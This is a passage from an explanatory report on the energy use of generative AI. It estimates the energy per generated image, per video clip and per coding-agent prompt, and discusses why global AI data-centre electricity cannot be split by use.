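| Steps | 10 | 50 | 5-fold |
| Resolution | 256 × 256 | 1,024 × 1,024 | 17-fold in computation |
| Guidance | Off | On | 2-fold |
| All three together | – | – | 170-fold in computation |
| Measured GPU energy per image | 0.051 Wh | 3.58 Wh | 70-fold |

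The larger picture has 16 times as many pixels and needs slightly more than 16 times the computation, because the network compares every patch with every other, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches.

Measured energy rose less than computation because small pictures are inefficient to make. A 256 by 256 pixel image has only 256 patches, and Iyengar and colleagues suspect that moving data then accounts for a larger share of the energy. In the rest of their tests, energy rose almost in proportion to computation. Flux used about 7.4 times as much energy with four-byte numbers as with two-byte ones.

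Two older models show the effect of resolution alone. SDXL and SDXL Turbo have the same size and design, but SDXL makes images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and Turbo makes images of 512 by 512. AI Energy Score lists SDXL at 1.64 Wh per image on an H100 and Turbo at 0.39 Wh, a 4.3-fold difference for four times as many pixels.

Newer services save energy by generating images in fewer steps. Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, timed 8-step image generation on a B200 chip. Its fastest time for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image was 0.87 seconds. The model was apparently Qwen-Image, since the speed-up matches the one Baseten gives for that model. Baseten did not measure energy, but the B200 draws at most 1,000 watts according to IntuitionLabs, so the image took no more than 0.24 Wh.

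Baseten's upper limit is about a fifteenth of the 3.58 Wh that Qwen-Image used at its highest setting on the older A100. Fewer steps, a newer chip and four-bit numbers all contribute to the difference, and the pictures may not be equally good. However, *The Hidden Cost of an Image* reports that compact number formats raised energy use for most of the models it tested. It also found that some of the models with the best pictures were among the most efficient.

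### Seven models on a B200

The Michigan study's image results, from January 2026, cover seven open models with 0.6 to 12 billion weights, run at their default settings of 20 to 50 steps. Like the study's text results, they include only GPU energy and are for each model's most efficient configuration on B200 chips. The energy per image is the energy of each batch divided by the number of images in it.

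The version of SANA 1.5 with 1.6 billion weights used the least energy per image, and FLUX.1 Dev, the largest model, used the most, about 20 times as much. The paper plots the individual values but doesn't list them. Judging by the chart's scale, FLUX.1 Dev used roughly 6 to 8 kilojoules, or about 2 Wh, which puts SANA at about 0.1 Wh.

Among the models in between, size was a poor predictor of energy use. Hunyuan-DiT, with 1.5 billion weights, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8.1 billion. Chung and colleagues attribute this largely to the number of steps, which was 50 for the smaller model and 28 for the larger. But the smaller model took only 1.8 times as many steps, while the larger has 5.4 times as many weights, so other design differences must matter too. For example, Stable Diffusion 3.5 keeps separate weights for text and for image patches, so each patch passes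 through only about half of the weights.

Newer chips save less energy on images than on text. At the same limit on waiting time, the B200's median energy saving over the H100 was 15%, compared with 35% for text models. The B200 used less energy in 18 of 21 comparisons, and the exceptions were mostly small models, which fit on an H100 and leave part of a B200 unused.

With Google's overhead factor of 1.72 and the US average grid, generating an image with SANA uses about 0.2 Wh of data centre electricity and causes about 0.06 g of CO₂e. With FLUX.1 Dev, it uses about 3.4 Wh and causes about 1.2 g. Google measured the overhead factor for text, so it may be too high for image models, which use the accelerators more heavily relative to the rest of the server.

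### Where the sixtyfold gap came from

The belief that images use far more energy than text comes in large part from *Power Hungry Processing* by Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023). They tested 88 models on ten tasks, running 1,000 requests from each of three datasets and repeating every run ten times. Generating an image took an average of 2.9 Wh, more than 60 times the average of 0.047 Wh for generating a piece of text.

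The text in that test was only ten tokens long. The average conversation answer in the Michigan study has 717 tokens but uses about the same energy, 0.05 Wh. Luccioni and colleagues counted the energy used by processors, memory and the idle chips in the same server, while the Michigan group counted only the energy used by the active GPUs. The older test also ran requests one at a time on A100 chips, which wastes more energy on text than on images.

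The energy used per image also varied widely. The median image took 1.35 Wh, less than half the mean, and the least efficient model used 11.49 Wh, about four times the mean. An early version of the paper used an estimate of 12 Wh for charging a smartphone, so an image from that model took almost as much energy as a full charge. The US Environmental Protection Agency has since changed its estimate to 22 Wh, and the published version gives about half a charge.

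### One image compared with text

The table compares an image with three kinds of text, counting only the energy the chips use. The figure for the agent is Hausfather's average of 150 Wh per prompt divided by 1.72, so it depends on assumptions about both energy per token and overhead.

| Output | Chip energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation answer, average | 0.05 Wh | Measured |
| Image, SANA 1.5 1.6B | About 0.1 Wh | Measured, read from a chart |
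| Science answer with reasoning, average | 1.28 Wh | Measured |
| Image, FLUX.1 Dev | About 2 Wh | Measured, read from a chart |
| Coding agent, average prompt | About 90 Wh (35–170) | Estimated |

An image takes roughly 2 to 40 times as much energy as a short answer, so the common claim that images take more energy than text still holds for ordinary chat, but not for reasoning. A science answer takes as much energy as about a dozen SANA images, or about two-thirds of one FLUX.1 Dev image. One prompt to a coding agent takes as much energy as 40 to 50 FLUX.1 Dev images.

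How an image compares with a text answer also depends on the size of the language model. In *We did the math on AI's energy footprint*, Willison summarises MIT Technology Review's estimates that one image uses 20 times as much energy as an answer from a small Llama model, but only a third as much as an answer from the largest.

The ratio of an image's energy use to a text query's varies widely with the image model's settings. Iyengar and colleagues write that an image can take up to 10 times the energy of a ChatGPT query, but they compare Qwen-Image's highest setting, counting only the GPU, with an OpenAI figure that may cover much more. Google's chips use 0.14 Wh for the median Gemini prompt. An image from Qwen-Image took 26 times as much at the highest setting and about a third as much at the lowest.

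Tests with a batch size of one instead favor images over text. On AI Energy Score, SDXL used 1.64 Wh per image, the most of any image model listed, while the small language model SmolLM3-3B used 12.8 Wh per reasoning answer. Batching saves more energy for text than for images. In *The ML.ENERGY Benchmark*, accepting a slower response cut energy by 44% for a chat model and by 21% for an image model, compared with the fastest settings.

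### Images made inside chat assistants

Some chat assistants don't rely on diffusion alone to generate images. Scope3, a company that measures emissions from advertising, describes OpenAI's GPT-4o image generation as a new approach, after diffusion models such as DALL-E. GPT-4o generates an image as a sequence of tokens, much as it generates text. Each token represents part of the picture, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

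When a model generates an image as tokens, the energy depends on the number of image tokens and the energy per token, rather than on the number of denoising steps. As with text, larger batches lower the energy per token, and a long conversation before the image raises it.

If a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image took 4,096 tokens, and each token used 0.151 to 0.312 joules, as it did for Qwen 3 32B, the image would use roughly 0.17 to 0.36 Wh of chip energy, which is within the range for diffusion models. But the number of tokens is an assumption, and a commercial model could be much larger than 32 billion weights.

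Of the best-known company figures, Google's 0.24 Wh excludes image requests, and OpenAI has not said whether its 0.34 Wh for an average query includes them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all declined to give MIT Technology Review useful energy figures for its 2025 investigation, according to Willison.

### The drafts behind one kept image

People rarely keep the first picture they generate. Flops and Finance's *How much does it cost to generate an image?* notes that users of image tools often make four at a time by default. As with a coding agent's failed attempts, the discarded pictures belong in the total:

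**energy per kept image = energy per image × images per prompt × prompts tried**

Someone who makes four images per prompt and finds a good one on the third prompt has generated twelve images. This uses about 1.2 Wh of chip energy with SANA and 24 Wh with FLUX.1 Dev. The three prompts are an assumption, but even one prompt with four images uses four times the published figure for one image.

Making drafts at low settings avoids most of this energy use. Twelve Qwen-Image pictures at the highest setting would take 43 Wh on an A100, while twelve at the lowest setting and one at the highest would take 4.2 Wh. This saves energy only if the small drafts are good enough to choose from and the final version keeps what the user liked. A fresh run at a higher resolution may not keep it. Another option is to enlarge the chosen draft with a separate model, which Chung, Liu and colleagues suggest may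 use less energy than generating the image at full size.

### Reading images and video

Many language models can also take images as input, for example to describe a photograph or read a chart. Chung and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen 3 on text alone and on text with images or video. With an image in the prompt, each token of the answer took 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy as with text alone. With a video, it took 1.3 to 15 times as much.

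The increase has three causes. An extra network, the encoder, has to convert the picture into tokens before the language model can use it. The encoder and those tokens take up memory, which can reduce the batch size. The server's CPUs also have to prepare the picture for the encoder, for instance by cutting it into tiles, which can leave the GPU idle.

The third reason mattered most for the smallest model, which has 8 billion weights. The processors could not prepare pictures fast enough to keep the GPU busy, so the model's batches shrank sharply with images and even more with video, although the GPU still had memory to spare. A faster GPU would not help such a server, because it would spend even more of its time waiting.

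Reading a picture still usually takes less energy than making one with a large model. If reading a picture took 5.2 times the 0.05 Wh of an average conversation answer, it would use about 0.27 Wh, compared with about 2 Wh for a FLUX.1 Dev image. On AI Energy Score, specialised models that only label a picture used far less, at 0.0003 to 0.0026 Wh per picture, and older models that write a short caption used 0.05 to 0.18 Wh.

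## A generated video clip

In published tests of open models, generating a clip a few seconds long used between 0.1 and 360 Wh of chip energy. Most of that spread comes from differences in model size, resolution and number of frames.

### Why length and resolution add up so fast

A video diffusion model removes noise from all the frames of a clip at once, so that objects keep their shape as they move. At every step, it compares each patch of each frame with every other patch in the clip.

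Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2025), in *Video Killed the Energy Budget*, worked out what this costs for Wan 2.1, an open model that comes in versions with 1.3 and 14 billion weights. The number of patches is

**patches = (1 + frames / 4) × (height / 16) × (width / 16)**

The model squeezes four frames into one, and each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels. A clip of 81 frames at 720 by 1,280 pixels has 76,500 patches, compared with 4,096 for a typical 1,024 by 1,024 image. For the smaller Wan model, the paper's formulas then simplify to

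**operations per pass = 32 × (29 × patches × 2,048² + 4 × patches² × 2,048)**

The network has 32 layers, and 2,048 numbers describe each patch. The first term covers work on each patch separately and grows in proportion to the number of patches. The second covers comparisons between patches and grows with the square of the number of patches. In this clip, the comparisons make up 84% of the computation.

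With 50 steps and guidance on (two passes per step), generating the clip takes about 183 quadrillion operations. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 46% of its peak speed would take 406 seconds to do them and, at 700 watts, would use 79 Wh. The measured values were 410 seconds and 78.8 Wh. This match is weak evidence for the formula, because the researchers chose the 46% to fit their own measurements. Checking whether the formula still works at other settings is a better test.

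| Setting varied | Range | Effect on energy | Average error in energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 256 × 256 to 3,520 × 1,980 | Grows with the square of the pixel count | 11.6% |
| Frames | 4 to 100 | Grows with the square of the frame count | 6.6% |
| Denoising steps | 1 to 200 | Grows in proportion | 1.9% |

By the formula, doubling the clip to 161 frames would raise its energy use about 3.5-fold, to roughly 270 Wh. Two separate clips of the original length would use 158 Wh in total. Doubling both the height and the width would raise energy use about 14-fold.

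A single clip is also enough to keep an H100 busy, because the main operations reach the chip's arithmetic limit at a few hundred patches and a clip has tens of thousands. Batching clips, like batching images, therefore saves much less energy than batching text, so tests that run one clip at a time are a reasonable guide to energy use in a busy service.

### Seven models on one chip

Delavande and colleagues also compared seven models at their default settings, running 50 prompts through each on one H100 GPU. They measured the energy used by the GPU and CPU and estimated the energy used by the memory. The figures exclude the rest of the server, cooling and idle time. The last column shows the total energy divided by the clip's playing time.

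| Model | Clip | GPU only | GPU, processor and memory | Total per second of video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnimateDiff | 1.6 s, 512 × 512 | 0.12 Wh | 0.14 Wh | 0.09 Wh |
| LTX-Video | 5.0 s, 512 × 704 | 3.2 Wh | 3.7 Wh | 0.7 Wh |
| CogVideoX-2B | 6.1 s, 480 × 720 | 8.3 Wh | 9.7 Wh | 1.6 Wh |
| CogVideoX-5B | 6.1 s, 480 × 720 | 21.6 Wh | 25.3 Wh | 4.1 Wh |
| Mochi 1 | 2.8 s, 480 × 848 | 44.7 Wh | 52.1 Wh | 18.6 Wh |
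| Wan 2.1 1.3B | 5.4 s, 720 × 1,280 | 78.8 Wh | 90.5 Wh | 16.8 Wh |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 5.4 s, 720 × 1,280 | 360 Wh | 415 Wh | 77 Wh |

The highest energy use is nearly 3,000 times the lowest when measured per clip, but about 900 times when measured per second of video. Mochi uses less energy per clip than the small Wan model but more per second, because its clip is about half as long and plays at 30 frames a second instead of 15.

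Either the time or the energy reported for LTX-Video is probably wrong. Using 3.16 Wh in 9.7 seconds would take about 1,170 watts, well above the roughly 700 watts that an H100 can draw.

The researchers did not rate the clips' quality. AnimateDiff's low figure is for a clip of 16 small frames made in four steps, which few people would accept in place of a five-second clip from Wan.

The paper estimates that a clip from the small Wan model uses about 30 times the energy of an image and 2,000 times that of a text answer. Both comparisons rely on the 2023 study by Luccioni and colleagues, in which the text was only ten tokens long. Compared with the newer Michigan measurements, the clip uses about as much GPU energy as 40 images from FLUX.1 Dev or 1,500 ordinary chat answers.

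### One Wan model, 80 Wh or 415 Wh

Chung and colleagues measured five open video models and found that they used between 26 kilojoules and 1.16 megajoules per clip, or 7 to 322 Wh. Like their other results, these figures cover only GPU energy, with each model at its most efficient settings on B200 chips. HunyuanVideo used the most, for a clip of 129 frames at 720p. That is about 2.5 Wh per frame, slightly more than FLUX.1 Dev uses to generate an image.

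HunyuanVideo used about four times as much energy as the 14-billion-weight Wan model, which implies that Wan used roughly 80 Wh. Delavande and colleagues report 415 Wh for the same Wan model.

An earlier test explains the gap. Hugging Face's *How Much Power does a SOTA Open Video Model Use?* (2025) reports measurements of the model Delavande and colleagues used, on the same type of chip but at a lower resolution.

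| | Delavande and colleagues | Hugging Face | Chung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 720 × 1,280 | 480 × 832 | 480 × 832 |
| Steps | 50 | 60 | Default |
| Chip | H100 | H100 | B200 |
| GPU energy | 360 Wh | 94 Wh | About 80 Wh |
| With processor and memory | 415 Wh | 109 Wh | Not counted |

Resolution accounts for most of the difference. The larger frame has 2.3 times as many pixels, and each denoising step took 4.6 times as much GPU energy. Counting the processor and memory adds another 15%.

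The choice of chip has little effect on energy use. At the same limit on waiting time, the B200 used less energy than the H100 in 11 of 14 video comparisons, but the median saving was only 4%. Scaling the Hugging Face result from 60 steps to 50 gives 78 Wh, almost the same as the Michigan figure. The two studies therefore agree on the model's energy use, and a figure for "Wan 2.1" is hard to interpret without the resolution.

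Resolution can also affect energy use more than model size does. In the Michigan tests, CogVideoX 1.5, which has 5 billion weights, used more energy than the Wan model, which has 14 billion, largely because CogVideoX made frames of 768 by 1,360 pixels.

As with images, Google's overhead factor of 1.72 is probably too high for the Wan clip. The processors and memory used 43% as much energy as the accelerators for Google's text prompts, but only 15% as much for the clip. Applying the factor to Wan's 360 Wh gives about 620 Wh of data centre electricity. Multiplying the measured total of 415 Wh by Google's average PUE of 1.09 gives about 450 Wh, with no allowance for idle machines. On the average US grid, at 341 g of CO₂e per kWh, the high-resolution clip therefore causes about 150 to 210 g of CO₂e, and the low-resolution one about 40 to 55 g.

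### Where the 944 Wh figure came from

The most widely quoted figure for AI video is 944 Wh (3.4 megajoules) for five seconds. It comes from MIT Technology Review's May 2025 investigation, which drew on Luccioni's experiments with CogVideoX. Masley quotes the passage in *Reactions to MIT Technology Review's report on AI and the environment*. An older version of the model, released in August, made grainy clips at eight frames a second and used 109,000 joules (30 Wh) for each. A larger version, released three months later, used 944 Wh for each five-second clip at 16 frames a second.

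The newer model was almost certainly CogVideoX 1.5. Its developers released it on 8 November 2024, according to project notes collected by ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. The figure therefore describes a model that is now two years old.

The 3.4 megajoules also covers more than the chips. For text and images, the magazine doubled the measured GPU energy to allow for cooling and the rest of the data centre. It reported that the clip took over 700 times as much energy as a high-quality image, which fits a comparison of 3.4 megajoules with the image's doubled figure of 4,402 joules. The 3.4 megajoules must therefore be a doubled figure too, and the GPU energy would then be about 1.7 megajoules, or 470 Wh. *Toward Sustainable Generative AI* (2025), a review of research on AI's carbon footprint, gives the full 3.4 megajoules as GPU energy, which is twice this estimate.

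Even 470 Wh is high. A chip drawing 700 watts would have to run for 40 minutes to use that much energy. Chung and colleagues also measured CogVideoX 1.5, and no model in their tests used more than 322 Wh. The magazine's clip may have had more frames, or the software may have been less efficient.

| Clip | GPU energy per second of video |
|---|---|
| LTX-Video, 512 × 704 | 0.6 Wh |
| Wan 2.1 14B, 480 × 832 | 17 Wh |
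| Wan 2.1 14B, 720 × 1,280 | 67 Wh |
| CogVideoX 1.5, MIT Technology Review (half of the published total) | 94 Wh |

The energy used in a day of AI use can depend mostly on the choice of video model. The magazine's example was a charity runner who asks 15 questions, makes ten images and tries three times to get a five-second video, using 2.9 kWh in total. Masley points out that the three videos account for 98% of this. The total would be about 0.6 kWh with the low-resolution Wan clip and the same doubling for overhead, or about 0.06 kWh with LTX-Video.

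### Fewer steps and other savings

Cutting the number of denoising steps reduces energy use predictably. Developers can use a method called distillation to train a second model that produces in a few steps what the original produces in dozens. If a distilled version of the large Wan model needed 4 steps instead of 50, its high-resolution clip would take about 29 Wh of GPU energy instead of 360 Wh. If it also needed only one pass per step, the clip would take about 14 Wh.

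Those two figures were calculated from the measured 360 Wh rather than tested, and they don't indicate how good the clip would look. None of the three studies measured a distilled version of Wan.

Delavande and colleagues ran the public version of Wan without the speed-ups its developers describe. Caching, which reuses results that barely change from one step to the next, makes generation up to 1.62 times as fast, and storing numbers in a more compact format makes it about 1.27 times as fast. If the two effects multiply and energy use falls in proportion to running time, the high-resolution clip would use about 175 Wh.

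Choosing the smaller frame saves more energy than both measures together. Generating at 480 by 832 pixels cuts the energy of each step by a factor of 4.6 and requires no change to the software. As with images, users can also save energy by drafting at low resolution.

### What commercial services disclose

No commercial video service is known to have published its energy use per clip. Google has given no figure for its video model, Veo, and OpenAI never gave one for its own, Sora. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026), funded by the BBC, Spotify, Sky and Netflix, concludes that a lack of data makes emissions hard to quantify.

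OpenAI discontinued Sora's website and app in 2026, shortly after Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) spent 54 days recording the videos on Sora's public feed for *Measured from the feed*. Veo is still running, and its users make about 660 million clips a year in Flow, Google's video tool, according to counts collected in the same paper. Several other companies publish how many videos they generate, but estimating the energy used also requires knowing the model and the videos' length and resolution.

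Coignion and colleagues modelled the whole industry and estimate that the average commercial clip in 2026 takes 24.4 Wh of GPU energy, about a quarter of what the low-resolution Wan clip used. Their estimate rises to about 100 Wh per clip when they include idle machines, cooling, storage and training.

Training makes up about a third of that total. Without it, the total is about 67 Wh, or 2.8 times the GPU energy. Google's measured factor for text is 1.72. Video services may leave more of their machines idle, but the estimate uses assumed values, and the paper treats every provider as if it used one typical model.

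Individual services could differ a lot from this average. The paper cites a measured efficiency for Veo 3 about 3.3 times better than the one it assumes for the industry in 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether Google's newer versions have kept that advantage or used it to make longer and sharper clips.

### Replacing film shoots or adding to them

AI companies have argued that generating video has a smaller footprint than the film shoots and travel it can replace. MIT Technology Review replied that this claim is hard to test and ignores the extra video people may generate once it is cheap. Willison shares these doubts and does not find it credible to compare a five-second clip with a full film production.

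A fairer comparison is between the footprint of a finished AI video, including every discarded attempt, and that of a film shoot. The marketing agency fifty-five estimated the AI side of this comparison for a 30-second advertisement. According to Le Fil IA's *Comment réduire l’empreinte carbone des vidéos générées par IA* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, the team generated 500 texts, 4,000 images and 926 videos, which together caused about 120 kg of CO₂e, roughly as much as making a laptop. An amateur video typically takes fewer than 50 attempts.

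Even if the videos caused all of the emissions, each attempt would account for a modest 130 g at most. The total is large because the team made so many attempts. If each clip lasted about five seconds, the finished advertisement would need only six, so more than 99% of the generated video would have gone unused.

Whether the advertisement saved emissions depends on what it replaced. If a conventional shoot would have emitted one tonne of CO₂e, at least one in eight generated advertisements would have to replace such a shoot to cut emissions overall. The companies' argument is plausible for work that would otherwise need flights, sets and a crew. But many productions use both generated video and conventional filming, and fifty-five's 120 kg comes on top of any emissions from filming. According to Coignion and colleagues, Netflix reported in July 2026 that about 300 of its titles used generative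 AI somewhere in their production.

The argument is much weaker for consumer services. People posted 3.3 million videos to Sora's public feed in the 54 days the researchers recorded. Few of those can have replaced a film shoot, and if nobody would otherwise have filmed a clip, all the energy used to generate it is additional.

Growth in demand could also outweigh gains in efficiency. Coignion and colleagues estimate that generated video will use about 724 gigawatt-hours of electricity in 2026. In their main scenario, the number of clips grows about 13-fold by 2030, but electricity use grows 74-fold because the clips also become longer and sharper. GPU energy per clip rises from 24.4 to 214 Wh despite more efficient chips and software. If the number, length and resolution of clips all stayed at 2026 levels, the same improvements would cut GPU energy per clip to 10.2 Wh.

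These growth rates are assumptions, and the researchers note that cost could slow growth. Video is so expensive to generate that companies may limit it or give it up, as OpenAI did with Sora. Cheaper generation would give companies less reason to limit video, so a more efficient model could use less energy per clip and still raise total energy use.

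## The world's AI data centres: why the total cannot be split by use

Coignion and colleagues based their figure of 724 gigawatt-hours for generated video on an estimate of how many clips people make. The best-known total for AI is based instead on the number of servers in the world's data centres. In April 2026, the IEA estimated that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 485 billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before. AI-focused data centres used about 155 TWh of this, according to Ritchie, and their consumption had grown by 50% in a year.

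The larger figure is about 1.5% of the world's electricity and the smaller one about 0.5%. Over a year, 155 TWh is an average draw of 17.7 gigawatts (GW). Nobody has published how much of that electricity went to chat, code, images or video, and the split cannot be calculated with the IEA's method.

### Servers, not requests

The IEA's model starts from shipments of servers to data centres, using figures from the research firm Omdia. In simplified form, the calculation is

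**electricity = servers in operation × average power × hours × overhead**

The overhead covers everything in the building besides the servers. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts servers at around 60% of a modern data centre's electricity on average, and storage and networking at about 5% each. Cooling uses from about 7% at an efficient site run by a large cloud company to over 30% at a less efficient one run by an ordinary business.

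None of these inputs depends on what a server is used for. A server that draws 7 kW adds the same amount to the total whether it is used to generate code, make videos or select advertisements.

The forecasts work the same way. The IEA expects data centres to use around 950 TWh in 2030 and AI-focused ones around 465 TWh, mainly because it expects yearly shipments of accelerators to grow by a factor of 2.2. It checks this growth against analysts' estimates that factories can make enough high-bandwidth memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The forecast therefore depends more on how many chips the industry can build and power than on what people will use them for.

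Even the current total is uncertain. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together used 110 TWh in 2024, but the IEA had to work out Amazon's share from its water use. The agency made its estimate for 2025 without reported figures for that year from any of the four.

The label "AI-focused" also describes the data centre rather than how its electricity is used. Some AI runs in conventional data centres, and AI-focused ones also contain storage and ordinary processors. The electricity AI uses could therefore be higher or lower than the 155 TWh.

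### Ten billion queries a day

The IEA compared its total with a deliberately high estimate for chat. It assumed 10 billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide and four times the 2.5 billion daily prompts that ChatGPT reportedly received in mid-2025. It also assumed 1 Wh per query, about three to four times the companies' own figures, to allow for some heavier requests.

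**10 billion × 1 Wh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year**

This is under 1% of the electricity used by all data centres and about 2% of the AI-focused total. At 0.3 Wh per query it would be 1.1 TWh, or 0.7% of the AI-focused total. Ritchie calls the rest the "missing" energy puzzle. The IEA did not calculate the 155 TWh by adding up queries, so the puzzle does not cast doubt on that figure. But no company that has published its energy use per query has also published how it divides its computing among different kinds of work.

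The same gap appears inside a single company. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Running 1.25 GW, the midpoint, at full power all year would take about 11 TWh. OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion would buy enough chip time to use 12 TWh, if an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and draws about 1.45 kW, including its share of the other computing equipment.

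Roughly half of OpenAI's computing in 2025 went to inference, which would have used about 5.5 TWh if the servers ran at full power. ChatGPT's 2.5 billion prompts a day, at Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, come to only 0.31 TWh a year, or about 6% of that. Servers rarely run at full power, but even at 60% the prompts would account for only 9%. The rest must be a mix of spare capacity, coding agents, images, video and requests from other companies' software, unless the average prompt uses more than 0.34 Wh.

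### Training and experiments

Training and research are the best-documented part of the remainder. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The $5 billion consists of $3 billion for training and an estimated $2 billion for research. The amounts come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year.

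Anthropic also spent more on developing models than on running them in 2025. It spent $4.1 billion on training, according to press reports collected by Epoch AI. The same reports put its revenue at $4.5 billion and its gross margin at 40%, which implies that inference cost $2.7 billion. Development therefore took about 60% of Anthropic's computing budget, compared with about 74% of OpenAI's in 2024 and half in 2025.

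These figures seem to conflict with the IEA's statement that energy use has already shifted "decisively from training to inference". The IEA gives no numbers for this shift. It could still be right about the world as a whole, because OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15% to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and many other companies run models without training large ones.

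Estimates based on famous training runs miss most of this electricity. Ritchie says even the largest models reportedly take less than 1 TWh to train, and gives 0.31 TWh for xAI's Grok 4. But only about a tenth of OpenAI's $5 billion went to the final runs that produced released models, according to Epoch AI. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. If xAI had the same ratio, its research and training together would have used about 3 TWh, nearly as much as the IEA's 10 billion daily queries.

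Spending is only an approximate guide to electricity use, because the price of an hour on the same chip varies. Epoch AI gives a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for 2024. This variation has less effect on a company's split between research and inference, provided both run on similar chips at similar prices.

### The split by company

More is known about who uses the chips than about what they use them for. Epoch AI measures computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same amount of arithmetic. Its central estimates for the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier AI laboratory and SpaceXAI.

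Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by 2026. Some had not yet been installed. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

The table divides the 155 TWh in proportion to computing power and rounds to the nearest 5 TWh. It assumes that all five laboratories split their computing evenly, as OpenAI did.

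| Part of the total | If 16 million were running | If 12 million were running |
|---|---|---|
| Research and training at the five laboratories | 30 TWh | 40 TWh |
| Inference at the five laboratories | 30 TWh | 40 TWh |
| Everyone else | 95 TWh | 75 TWh |

This division is rough because it applies end-of-year shares to a whole year's electricity and because newer chips do more arithmetic per kilowatt-hour than older ones. Still, research and training at five companies probably used several times as much electricity as the IEA estimates for the world's chat queries.

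About half or more of the total lies outside those laboratories. According to Epoch AI, this share likely includes smaller developers, companies running open models, and AI for biology, robotics, audio and recommendation. Much of the computing is rented. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power and says that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business. That business serves outside customers as well as businesses that use Gemini. A cloud company can measure the electricity a rented chip uses without knowing what the customer runs on it.

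### Coding agents

Agents use enough energy per person to matter even if few people use them. Hausfather's agent use, estimated from logs, is about 1.1 MWh a year. A million people with the same habits would use 1.1 TWh a year, about as much as 10 billion short chat answers a day.

Anthropic's accounts suggest that such estimates may be too low. At the same $2 an hour and 1.45 kW per chip, the $2.7 billion it spent on inference would correspond to about 2 TWh, or 440 Wh per dollar of revenue, compared with Couch's estimate of about 75 Wh. Part of this sixfold gap must come from assuming that the chips always run at full power, but at 60% of full power the figure would still be 3.5 times Couch's. Idle machines and cheap subscriptions could explain more of the gap.

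There is no comparable figure for how many people use agents, or how heavily. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity in general. The agent figure measures how much work the chips could do, so actual use may have grown at a different rate. *Data Insights* also reports that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month. An estimate of the agents' share in 2025 would therefore be a poor guide to late 2026.

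### Images and video

Video takes a lot of energy per clip, but the available counts are far too low for it to account for the unexplained part of the total. Coignion and colleagues' estimate of 724 gigawatt-hours for video in 2026 is about 0.5% of the 2025 total for AI-focused data centres. At their figure of 100 watt-hours per clip, this is about 20 million clips a day. Their estimate would have to be too low by a factor of about 20 for video to reach a tenth of the total.

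It would take even more images to use 15 TWh a year. An image from FLUX.1 Dev, the most demanding image model in the Michigan tests, uses about 3.4 Wh, including data centre overhead. At that rate, people would have to make 12 billion images a day, more than the IEA assumed for all text queries.

### Search, office software and advertising

Ritchie thinks the most plausible explanation is AI built into other services, such as search summaries, social media feeds, content moderation, advertising and translation. She offers this as conjecture, and the evidence is stronger for some of these services than for others.

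AI search summaries probably use little electricity. The 10 billion daily queries in the IEA's calculation match the number of internet searches, so an AI summary for every search would also use 3.65 TWh a year at 1 Wh each. At 0.24 Wh each, the figure for Google's median Gemini prompt, the summaries would use 0.9 TWh a year.

The nearest evidence for office software concerns Microsoft, which runs OpenAI's models itself, both in products such as Copilot and for customers who build software on them. Epoch AI thinks this might add around 25% to OpenAI's computing, and at most 50%. Scaled as in the table, that is about 4 to 8 TWh, but it covers far more than office work.

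Recommendation systems may use much more energy than chat. These models choose which posts and advertisements each person sees, and Instagram's now use the same basic design as language models. Meta owned roughly 10% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Outside analysts estimated in mid-2025 that it divided its chips about equally between recommendation and frontier AI. Half of Meta's share would use about 8 TWh, more than twice the IEA's figure for the whole world's text queries.

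Meta moved towards frontier AI late in the year, so the share going to recommendation may have fallen since. Google, TikTok and other companies run similar systems, but no estimate covers them all. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) says that the division between frontier AI and core business such as ad recommendation "is not necessarily a clean one", and that Epoch AI has no firm definition separating frontier AI from image and video generation.

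### Machines that wait

Idle machines account for about a tenth of the energy of Google's median text prompt. The same share of 155 TWh would be about 15 TWh, four times the IEA's estimate for chat. Google is unusually good at keeping its machines busy, so the overall share could be higher. When Lei and colleagues replayed commercial request patterns, idling used 7% to 65% of GPU energy.

The electricity a machine uses while on standby for chat is part of the footprint of chat, and Google's 0.24 Wh already includes it. Listing idle capacity as a separate use, next to chat, code and video, would count some electricity twice. Most laboratory measurements leave idle time out of the energy per request, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

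A shipped server uses no electricity until someone installs it, so an estimate based on shipments also has to assume how long installation takes. Depending on that assumption, 20% to 40% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 was not yet running.

### What would fill the gap

Subtracting the IEA's 3.65 TWh for text queries from 155 TWh leaves about 151 TWh. The table shows how much of each use would account for that remainder by itself.

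| Use | Energy | Amount needed |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.3 Wh | 1.4 trillion a day |
| Science answer with reasoning | 2.2 Wh | 190 billion a day |
| Image, FLUX.1 Dev | 3.4 Wh | 120 billion a day |
| Commercial video clip, 2026 average | 100 Wh | 4 billion a day |
| Coding agent, used as heavily as by Hausfather | 1.1 MWh a year | 137 million people |

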